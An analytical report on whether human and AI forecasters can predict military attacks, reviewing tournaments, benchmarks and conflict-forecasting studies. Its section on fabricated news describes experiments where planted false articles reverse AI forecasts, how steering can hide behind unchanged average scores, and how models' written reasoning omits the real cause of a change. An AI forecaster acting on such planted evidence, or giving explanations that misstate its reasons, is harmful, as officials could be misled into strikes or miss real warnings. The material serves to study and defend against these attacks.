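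An agency also can't safely borrow such a correction from another agency. Making the Canadian analysts' forecasts more extreme would have improved them, but the same change would have worsened the American forecasts near 70%. Stastny and Lehner couldn't firmly explain the poor American results, though they suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

### Combining people with machines

After ACE, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and machines forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Daniel Benjamin, Fred Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's system, which 1,085 people used to forecast 398 questions over eight months. The system showed some of them forecasts from statistical models, then combined human and machine forecasts. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group without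 machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they saw a machine's forecast than when they saw only historical data.

Models of this kind are most useful when there is a regular series of past data, such as monthly oil prices. No such series exists for a rival government's intentions, so the competition is only limited evidence for using such a system to predict an attack. It also took place before language models could read the news and give a probability for almost any question.

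Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simpler way to combine human and machine judgments on six sets of past decisions, two of which were geopolitical forecasts. A person and a machine each answer yes or no independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose the machine and both people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The first person and the machine are both right 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. The second person is right in 80% of those disagreements, which adds 25.6 percentage points and brings the total to 89.6%. A majority vote of three such people would be equally accurate, but this procedure requires a second person in only 32% of cases.

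Bringing in a second person only when the first person's forecast differs from the machine's would save an agency time on routine questions. With a warning of attack, the risk is that the two forecasts match because both are based on the same false report, and no second person would check it. An agency could require a second person whenever the forecast is that an attack is coming.

### How many of these questions were about an attack?

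Only some of the ACE questions can have been about the start of an attack. Known examples include one on clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and one, quoted by Campbell (2015), on whether there would be a significant attack on Israeli territory before 10 May 2014. If one in ten of the 303 yes-or-no questions in Martin's data was of this kind, there were about 30. If such attacks happened as often as the events in Stastny and Lehner's study, forecasters saw five or six attacks. This is a guess, but even three times as many would be far too few to show whether a forecast of 90% could be trusted, since that takes about 35 separate forecasts at that level.

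The time horizons are a better match. ACE forecasts covered 1 to 549 days, and most of the Canadian ones covered up to a year. An official's 30-day forecast is well within that range, though a forecast of war in three years is outside it.

A team's ACE score was an average over every day that a question was open, including the last few, when the answer was often obvious. The official has to decide earlier than that.

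Leech and Yagudin mention a subtler problem with this scoring, which affects questions of the form "will it happen by this date?". Such a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question about an attack runs for two months, and there is a 20% chance of an attack in the first month and none in the second. If the attack comes, the first month's forecast, p, makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the forecaster can safely say zero for the second month, which halves the penalty for the first. The expected score is

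0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² / 2

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p is one third, so a forecaster who believed the chance was 20% would do better by saying 33%. Nobody knows how many volunteers noticed this, but a developer who trained an AI forecaster to do well under the same rule could end up with a system that exaggerated the risk of attack.

The human records also come from fairly honest conditions, since governments lied to each other throughout these years but had little reason to deceive the volunteers in a forecasting tournament. If a rival knew that a government would bomb it, or call off an alert, because of a particular forecaster's number, the rival would have a strong reason to manipulate that number.

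The forecasts were also easier to score because they rarely affected policy, so they did little to change the outcomes they predicted. Samotin and colleagues report that analysts cited the classified prediction market in only about two finished intelligence reports a year.

The records do support using good human forecasters to decide where to look. A government that asked a trained group to rank 200 hostile pairs of states by risk would probably get a better ranking than it would from a few senior officials, and could move its satellites accordingly.

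### "Likely", "very likely" and the search for better numbers

American analysts usually give probabilities in words. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who had led their review, later said this meant odds of about three to one against. *Value of Precision* (2017), a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, reports that in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on numbers.

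Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in all the American agencies, has defined the words since January 2015:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
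| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

These definitions would have helped Kennedy, but they are too coarse for a decision that depends on a threshold probability. If a strike is justified only above 70%, "likely" covers forecasts on both sides of that threshold. The scale is weakest for rare events. In the example with 200 pairs of states, the 0.94% probability of attack after a warning was high enough to justify precautions, but it falls below the scale's lowest band.

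Analysts and researchers disagree about how many bands the probability scale should have. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* proposes four instead of seven. The former analyst who wrote it says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they have written and edited used the directive's framework, and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Mellers, speaking at a National Academies event, questioned whether seven bands were enough.

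The tournament data support Mellers, because the best forecasters lost the most accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts into seven bands. The former analyst is right that a scale is useless if nobody uses it, but that is a reason to let analysts write "65%", which is no harder than choosing between two adjectives. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also made explicit percentages its first recommendation, and advised the agencies to use polls of forecasters instead of another prediction market.

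Better evidence alone may not change the agencies' habits. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies had made so little use of the market and the ACE methods. Sixty percent cited reasons related to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that a crowd would devalue their expertise, and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% thought the methods were too hard to use or understand. All the interviewees already knew about the forecasting projects, so they may not be typical.

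*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND paper published in May, tries to avoid that resistance by proposing to add forecasting to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which colleagues argue from the adversary's point of view. For example, an analyst worried about an attack could list the steps that would lead to it, beginning with the rival calling up its reservists this week, and give each a probability and a date. By the third week, an official deciding whether to strike would have a scored record of forecasts about this rival. The record would be too short to establish calibration, but it could show that the expected preparations were not happening.

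## How AI forecasters have scored

AI forecasters have a larger public record than most intelligence agencies, because researchers can give them hundreds of questions at a time and publish every score. By July 2026, several systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the best-known of these tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But few of its questions were about one state attacking another, and tests on conflict give less reason for confidence.

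### How ForecastBench works

The institute has run ForecastBench since 2024. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that asking about the future removes the risk that a language model simply remembers the answer, as it might if asked who won a past election.

Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent events in each country. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern one-off events. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

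The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and have not taken part since. They and the latest models therefore have no questions in common, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, acknowledge. To compare them, the organisers adjust each score for difficulty. On market questions they subtract the error of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due:

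adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.08 on hard questions where the market scored 0.10, and another scores 0.05 on easy questions where the market scored 0.04. Subtracting the market's score gives −0.02 for the first and +0.01 for the second, so the first has the better adjusted score despite its larger raw error. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well different systems did on them.

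### From a clear gap to likely parity

On the July 2024 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111, and the best language model on the leaderboard scored 0.133. By January 2026, the adjusted gap had shrunk to 0.017. The best models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, and Bastani and his co-authors extrapolated that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year.

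In July, the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

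The institute tested whether each leading system's score was consistent with accuracy equal to the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that a system of equal accuracy would show a gap at least that large about 14% of the time by luck. All four values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test found no statistically significant difference between the systems and the superforecasters. This does not show that they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute also warned that its comparison relies on extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts and becomes less reliable over time.

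### What a forecast gains from searching

The most detailed public account of such a system is by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research the question separately, each deciding what to search for next in light of what it has found. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to settle them. The system was about as accurate as superforecasters but did less well against busy prediction markets:

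| Test | AIA Forecaster's Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench questions from July 2024 | 0.108 | 0.111 (superforecasters) |
| 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 (market price) |
| 64 live markets that closed within days | 0.100 | 0.111 (market price) |

The events in the first two tests had already happened, so the researchers had to keep later news out of the search results. They estimated that about 1.65% of results still leaked some of it, and found that even pessimistic corrections for these leaks barely changed the score. The third test avoids this problem, but its 64 questions are too few to show that the system beat the market.

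The live test also shows how much the system depends on search. Without search, its Brier score was 0.361, considerably worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% on every question.

The system's last step moves its forecast away from 50%, using the formula that the Good Judgment Project applied to its own forecasts. Alur and colleagues set the formula's exponent at √3 because they found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. This turns 69% into 80%. Cassi leaves the step out, having found that current models are already broadly well calibrated.

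### Was it a fair race?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the parity announcement within days in *Not So Fast*. It objects that AI systems improve every few months while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, differ little from dataset questions.

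The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the 2024 scores is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute had said much the same. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that comparing the human score with a single model's is unfair to the model. The human score is the median of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This matters less for Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

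The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have released results by early December. If the new round keeps the old format, it will update the human scores but will not test superforecasters working as a team.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that the systems may be copying the market. The institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this more thoroughly in August by comparing 527 entries with the price that came with each question. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the price would have, and none scored significantly better.

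Without that correction, two entries beat the market price, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to use the uncorrected results for these two because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began. The best system and the best humans therefore probably add a little information beyond the market price. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

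The institute also ran some of its own simpler models, which lacked the tools that the leading systems use, twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. It converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The AIA Forecaster, which can search, beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions even without seeing it, with a Brier score of 0.085 against 0.096, but the test covered only 76 questions and used past events.

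An official worried about a secret attack may have no useful prediction market price to start from. Even if a market covers the question, its traders have mostly read the same public news as the official's AI system, so a scare could move both forecasts together. Good Judgment reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. An AI forecaster that relied on those prices would have shifted its forecast with them.

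An AI model can improve existing forecasts even when its own are less accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four older open models on 4,974 questions. The best model's error was 25% higher than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones reduced error by about 3% compared with the existing forecasts alone. The benefit roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. An intelligence agency that wants a second opinion from an AI forecaster should therefore ask for it before showing the system its analysts' views.

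### Metaculus's professionals and the bots

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by having professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions each season. Its head-to-head score is zero when a team of the ten best bots does as well as a team of ten professionals, and negative when the bots do worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 they had reached −1.25.

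AI forecasters scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 season (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The professionals were still ahead, but with a p-value of 0.935, the gap is no evidence that they were more skilled. Good Judgment said in July that the professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of 2025 but is now out of date.

The average bot is much weaker than the best ones. Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. An official who hears that AI matches expert forecasters still needs to know which system produced the forecast. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot.

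Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. Humans took first and second place in spring 2026 and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot led the summer contest, and bots held five of the top ten places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. However, he also works with a company that makes one of the leading bots.

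These contests include some forecasts of war. One of the Cup's questions, for example, was whether the United States would attack Iran. But a bot can finish near the top by being slightly better on elections, prices and sports, so its overall ranking does not show how well it does on the one or two questions about an attack. The few scores reported separately for geopolitics are unstable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without search on past market questions, including 34 on geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.10 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.23, although their overall scores differed by only 0.01. With so few questions, an agency could not tell whether the older model was really better at geopolitics.

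Progress may also slow. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what remains unexplained is chance. Astral Codex Ten calls this a serious argument and says another year or two of results should test it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, better models will not produce many more near-certain forecasts of war than good analysts already do.

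### Judging a conflict by the country's name

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, only on conflict. For 22 countries, the models predicted whether deaths from armed conflict over 30 days would rise above 130% of their recent level. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases. The models received only the country's name and the dates.

Llama gave its blanket warnings for the countries with the least news coverage, while GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most: Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. In both groups, the models were classifying countries as violent or calm rather than predicting change.

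A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better using eleven measures of recent violence and no information about which country they came from. The study compares them by F1 score, which rewards catching escalations and penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (all alarms + all escalations)

The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Predicting escalation in every case would also have scored 0.333. Giving the language models a count of violent events for each of the previous three months lowered their scores, GPT-4o's to 0.168.

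Even the regression, which scored best, would be a poor guide to using force. Based on the published figures, it raised about 256 alarms, of which 78 (30%) were true, compared with a base rate of 20%. An alarm was only about 1.75 times as likely before an escalation as before a quiet month.

These results are weak evidence of how a current system that can search would perform. Neither language model had access to news, and both are now several generations old. The regression also had better data, since it used deaths as well as numbers of events. Most of the cases were about whether an existing conflict would get worse, not whether one state would attack another. Newer systems may still share a fault the study identified, which is basing answers on a country's reputation. An analyst could test for this by giving a system the same troop movements twice, changing only the names of the countries,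 and seeing whether the probability changes.

### Early warning of new wars

Statistical early-warning systems have been used to forecast conflict for longer than language models have. One of the best known is ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. Systems like this get much of their accuracy from the fact that a country with heavy fighting this month will probably have heavy fighting next month.

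Recent violence is little help as a predictor in a country that has been at peace for years. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting an outbreak there the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. They found that changes in the topics newspapers cover provide some useful warning when there has been no recent violence. Changes in the level of fighting are difficult to predict even where a conflict is under way. In the ViEWS contest, most models did worse than a forecast of no change.

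A good average score for such a system is therefore mostly evidence of how well it forecasts wars that have already started, most of which are civil wars. Those forecasts could help an aid agency decide where to send food next month. The score is weak evidence of how well the system predicts attacks between states that are not already fighting, because the data contain so few examples.

### Five models on the eve of the Iran war

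The closest public test to the official's problem covers the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave five models the news published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The war began after the models' training had ended, so the answers could not have been in their training data.

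On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models considered whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. In a separate question, they considered whether it might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The study's scores imply these probabilities:

| Model | US strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
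| Qwen 3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

All five models put the chance of strikes at 75% or more, and the strikes happened. Their stated reasons were the size of the American build-up and the damage that withdrawing it would do to President Trump's credibility. This is evidence that current models can recognise an approaching attack from public news.

But three of the models also rated it more likely than not that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can prefer diplomacy and still end up bombing, but an official who had asked only the second question would have been much less alarmed.

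The question about strikes also had no deadline. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred before they finished writing, which gave every question at least a week. An answer of 80% could not have shown that an attack was imminent, because it did not mean that one was likely the next day, or even that month.

The models' confidence may have come partly from other people's estimates. One model's reasoning on a later question cites an 18 February report in which sources gave a 90% chance of military action. If that report was also in the material for 27 February, the models may have been repeating an insider's estimate, as some ForecastBench entries repeat the market's. The build-up was also unusually public, and models would have less to read before a surprise attack.

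Some later news seems to have leaked into the test. When the researchers asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude's answer mentioned that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in the Gulf. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, a change the study's timeline dates to 3 March. News sites often update articles under their original date, which may explain the leak. The published answers from 27 February show no sign of later news, but the researchers collected that day's news in the same way.

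The overall average score of 0.72 out of 1 is hard to interpret because the scoring method rewards exaggeration. Li and colleagues subtract the gap between forecast and outcome from 1, without squaring the gap. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance would therefore expect an average gap of 0.32 if they forecast 80%, but 0.20 if they forecast 100%. The researchers warn that some models may have gained from bold answers, and they treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

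On 2 March the models gave an average probability of 82% that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and Gemini gave 95%, but Iran had not done so when the study ended. The models did best on the economic effects of the war and worse on what governments would do, which is what a forecast of attack has to predict.

The study also covers only one crisis, and the researchers chose it because it became a war. A model that predicted war in every crisis would have looked just as good on 27 February. To find out how often an 80% forecast is a false alarm, researchers would need to run the same test on confrontations that ended without war, with questions written before anyone knew the outcome.

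Suppose an Iranian official had seen these forecasts on 27 February and wondered whether to strike the American bases first. The average, 81%, would have been a good estimate of the danger. But the official could not have learned from it whether a new offer in the nuclear talks could still prevent the attack, or whether an Iranian strike would make the American one worse. Those questions need conditional forecasts, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts first among the challenges that remain now that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions.

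## Experiments with fabricated news

An AI forecaster that searches the news uses what it finds as evidence, and almost anyone can add to the news. A company can pay a press-release service to distribute a story, and an unknown website can publish one for free. The search services that forecasting systems use collect this material along with reports from major newspapers. Someone can therefore change a forecast without breaking into the system, as long as they can guess the question it is answering. A question like "Will State B attack State A this month?" is easy to guess.

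Several parties could gain from moving that forecast. A state planning a surprise attack would want its victim's forecast to stay low. An ally or exile group that wanted the official's country to fight its enemy would want the forecast to rise, and so might a gambler who had bet on the outcome.

### What one false article can do

Two research teams tested this in 2026 by adding false articles to private copies of news archives, so none reached the public. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 ForecastBench questions with known answers and an archive of 17.4 million articles. Their forecasters ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than today's leading systems.

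One false article per question moved 56% of the forecasts it opposed across the 50% line. Five false articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Some of these forecasts would have changed anyway, since rerunning the forecaster moved 12% across the line. Adding five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30%, so the slant of the five false articles accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points.

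One false article raised the forecast probability by 0.13 on average. An increase of that size can change a decision even if the forecast stays below 0.50. In the airfield example, where a strike was justified above 0.40, it would raise a forecast of 0.30 to 0.43, which is enough to justify bombing.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The average shift was 0.215 when Lu and Zhang labelled the same five articles as coming from major news agencies, and 0.212 when they labelled them as coming from obscure websites. A human analyst would normally trust the major agencies much more.

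They also tested a more cautious version of one forecaster. They told it to give weight to base rates and be sceptical of single-source reports, and gave it only the five most relevant articles instead of ten. Without false articles, it was better calibrated than the ordinary version and had a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.25. But five false articles raised its forecasts by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary version, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. The stricter selection had removed more genuine articles than false ones, so about three quarters of the articles it read were false. When the five false articles argued against its original forecasts, its Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

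These models forecast poorly even without the fabricated news. Only 15% of the events happened, so even the cautious version would have scored better, at 0.13, by forecasting 15% every time. Better models might have been less affected by the fabricated news.

### Newer models and deployed systems

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models from leading companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. After reading a single false article, the models reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that the article opposed and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. The prediction-market rate was 51% for sports and 88% for politics, the category closest to war. A genuine article in the same position changed about a fifth of decisions, while the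 false one changed more than half.

A false article can mislead a system only if the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two deployed systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions and let them search the archive as they normally would. On politics questions, a simple system that searched once found the false article in 33% of runs, while the two rebuilt systems, which search many times, found it in 97% or 98%.

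| System, doing its own search on politics questions | Found the false article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system, one search | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 97% | 74% |

Thorough searching makes these systems good forecasters, but here it also made them more likely to find the one false report. The archives held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages, and a single article is much harder to find on the open web, so the rates for live systems are probably lower. Nobody has measured them, because that would mean publishing false news.

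The models' written explanations seldom included doubts about the invented event. In the simple system, 95% of explanations gave the event as the reason for the forecast, and 6% included doubts about whether it had happened. Doubts appeared more often in the AIA Forecaster, whose supervising model flagged in 29% of runs that the event rested on one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. The doubts were recorded only in the written output, so an official who saw just the number would not learn of them.

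Reading the model's explanation is not a reliable check either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed an influential source from what a forecasting model had read, and the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. Fabricated evidence can also mislead models on tasks other than forecasting. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 96% of a set of false claims, but only 64% after reading fabricated evidence for them.

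Genuine news can mislead a forecaster too. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) tested four models on 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine. When the models read English-language news, their predictions about territory were wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A model that already knew the outcomes was wrong just as often, so the bias came mainly from the news. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced the bias. A government whose sources all share one side's hopes could get a biased forecast even without enemy interference.

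### How a steered forecaster can keep its average score

On the share-price questions, false articles hardly changed average accuracy. The models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without them and 52% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The average hides two large changes that cancel out:

| Direction the false article supported | Questions | Right without the article | Right with it |
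|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The last figure is the weighted average of the two above it:

(87 × 0.15 + 96 × 0.86) / 183 ≈ 0.52

Zhang and Stadie decided whether each article would suggest a rise or a fall without knowing what the share price would do, so the articles were right about half the time. The models had also been right about half the time before seeing them, so the articles changed the models' forecasts but left their average accuracy about the same. An investor who checked only the average would not notice that the attacker was choosing the bets.

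This cancellation depends on share prices being almost unpredictable. If a forecaster were right 90% of the time and somebody steered all its answers in directions that were right only half the time, its users would soon notice the drop in accuracy. The doubling of the Brier score in Lu and Zhang's experiment is a similarly noticeable loss of accuracy.

A state that wanted to start a war would need to interfere only with questions that could justify one. Suppose a forecaster has answered 500 questions with an average Brier score of 0.100. On one of them, about an attack that is not coming, a false report raises its forecast from 0.05 to 0.90. The squared error on that question rises from 0.0025 to 0.81, but the average score rises only to about 0.102, a change no routine check would pick up. If an official orders a strike because of the 0.90 forecast, the question may never get a usable outcome,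 in which case even this small increase would not be recorded.

Calibration is easier to ruin, at least for forecasts of attack, because genuine alarms are rare. Suppose real evidence leads a well-calibrated system to forecast an 80% chance of attack about once a year. One year, a hostile state also uses false reports to produce two more 80% forecasts, each when the true probability is 1%. The expected number of attacks across the three forecasts is 0.80 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.82, so only about 27% of that year's 80% forecasts would be expected to come true. The system's earlier record would still be accurate, but it would cover only a period when nobody was trying to deceive the system.

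False reassurance may be even harder to detect. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, false articles that all supported the answer "no" moved 65% of the cautious forecaster's "yes" forecasts below 50%. The forecaster's Brier score still improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because most of the events didn't happen. A state preparing a surprise attack could therefore suppress the one correct warning while making its victim's forecasting system look more accurate.

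The effect was weaker for longer-range forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the test on ForecastBench's share-price questions, one article reversed 72% of the simple system's opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of its 30-day forecasts. For the AIA Forecaster, the figures were 53% and 38%. This is somewhat reassuring for an official using a 30-day forecast, but a government deciding whether to strike would also want forecasts for the next few days.

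### Two articles that contradict each other

In a crisis, one report may say that a rival's reservists have been called up and another that they are going home. If the two are equally strong evidence, they should cancel out; for example, a likelihood ratio of 10 followed by one of 1/10 leaves the odds unchanged.

On 41 share-price questions, Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles with opposite implications, expecting the models to become unsure. Without false articles, 68% of the forecasts were too small for an investor to act on. With both articles, that share fell to 31%, about the same as with one. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large with both articles as with none.

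Of the 614 explanations the models wrote after reading both articles, 83% mentioned that the articles conflicted, but none expressed uncertainty about which way the price would go. With a pair of articles about Texas Instruments, one model forecast a 4% rise when the favourable article came first and a 6.5% fall when that article came second. Without either article, the model had forecast a 0.6% rise.

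Averaging helped a little. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster combines ten forecasts, and 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on after both articles, still fewer than the 76% without them. These tests used share prices, and nobody has published the same test on forecasts of attack. An agency could easily run one on past crises before relying on a system, by adding a false alarm and a false denial to the file.

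### Defences and what they cost

Both teams also tested defences. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that false articles reversed.

| Defence | False articles | Reversed without it | Reversed with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model removes articles it judges false | 1 | 74% | 23% | Removes 47% of genuine new articles |
| Eight forecasts, each from a separate part of the archive; the system reports the median | 1 | 82% | 14% | Cuts the response to a genuine new article by about a third |
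| One forecast per article; the system reports the median | 1 | 56% | 18% | None found; the Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.22 |
| Approved publishers only | 5 | 74% | 14% | No loss of accuracy, but someone must verify who published each article |

Forecasts also change by chance from one run to the next, so the lower figures are close to what these systems would show without any false article. Each defence did much worse against attackers who adapted to it or published more false articles. For example, five false articles reversed 52% of opposing forecasts even when the system made a separate forecast from each article.

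Zhang and Stadie also combined the first two defences in the table. With both in place, one false article reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, about the rate expected by chance, though the strongest attack they tried still reversed 18%. The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast, compared with one for the simple system. It also works only for an organisation that controls its own archive, so it can't be used by a system that searches the open web.

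Removing suspicious articles would be especially harmful in early warning. The models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment could not check recent events, so they classified 98% of the false passages and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. The first true report that a rival is mobilising would be new, surprising and impossible for the model to confirm. A filter that removed half of such reports would prevent some unjustified strikes, but it would also leave the country less prepared for real attacks. A list of approved publishers has a similar drawback, because it could exclude the first photographs of the tanks if they appeared on a small local website.

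### Bets on war in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets give outsiders another way to influence AI forecasters, many of which read market prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five or leave it alone in each of 817 markets on the site Manifold. Other traders undid only about a quarter of the effect within a week, and more than half of it remained after 60 days. Markets with more traders recovered faster. The average market had only 27 traders at the time of the experiment, so a war market with millions of dollars in it should be harder to move.

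The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* reports that a military intelligence bulletin recommended using data from the prediction market Polymarket in threat assessments. Walberg (2026), in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market*, argues that a state could exploit this by secretly spending a few million dollars to raise the market's probability of a strike from 25% to 60%. Its rival might then conclude that an insider knew a strike was coming. This would cost far less than moving an aircraft carrier, but Walberg gives no case in which a state has done it.

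The documented cases involve false or disputed reports of battlefield events, apparently made for money. In mid-November 2025, a widely used online map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance into the town of Myrnohrad that had not happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the change coincided with the settlement of a bet on whether Russia would capture the town. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that gamblers had put $1.3 million into that market. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" but did not mention betting or say who was responsible. Responsible Statecraft found that the institute then removed a researcher's name from its website, and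 an unnamed source said he had been fired.

An AI forecaster that checked the map that night would have seen a false advance, reported by a source that any list of approved publishers would include.

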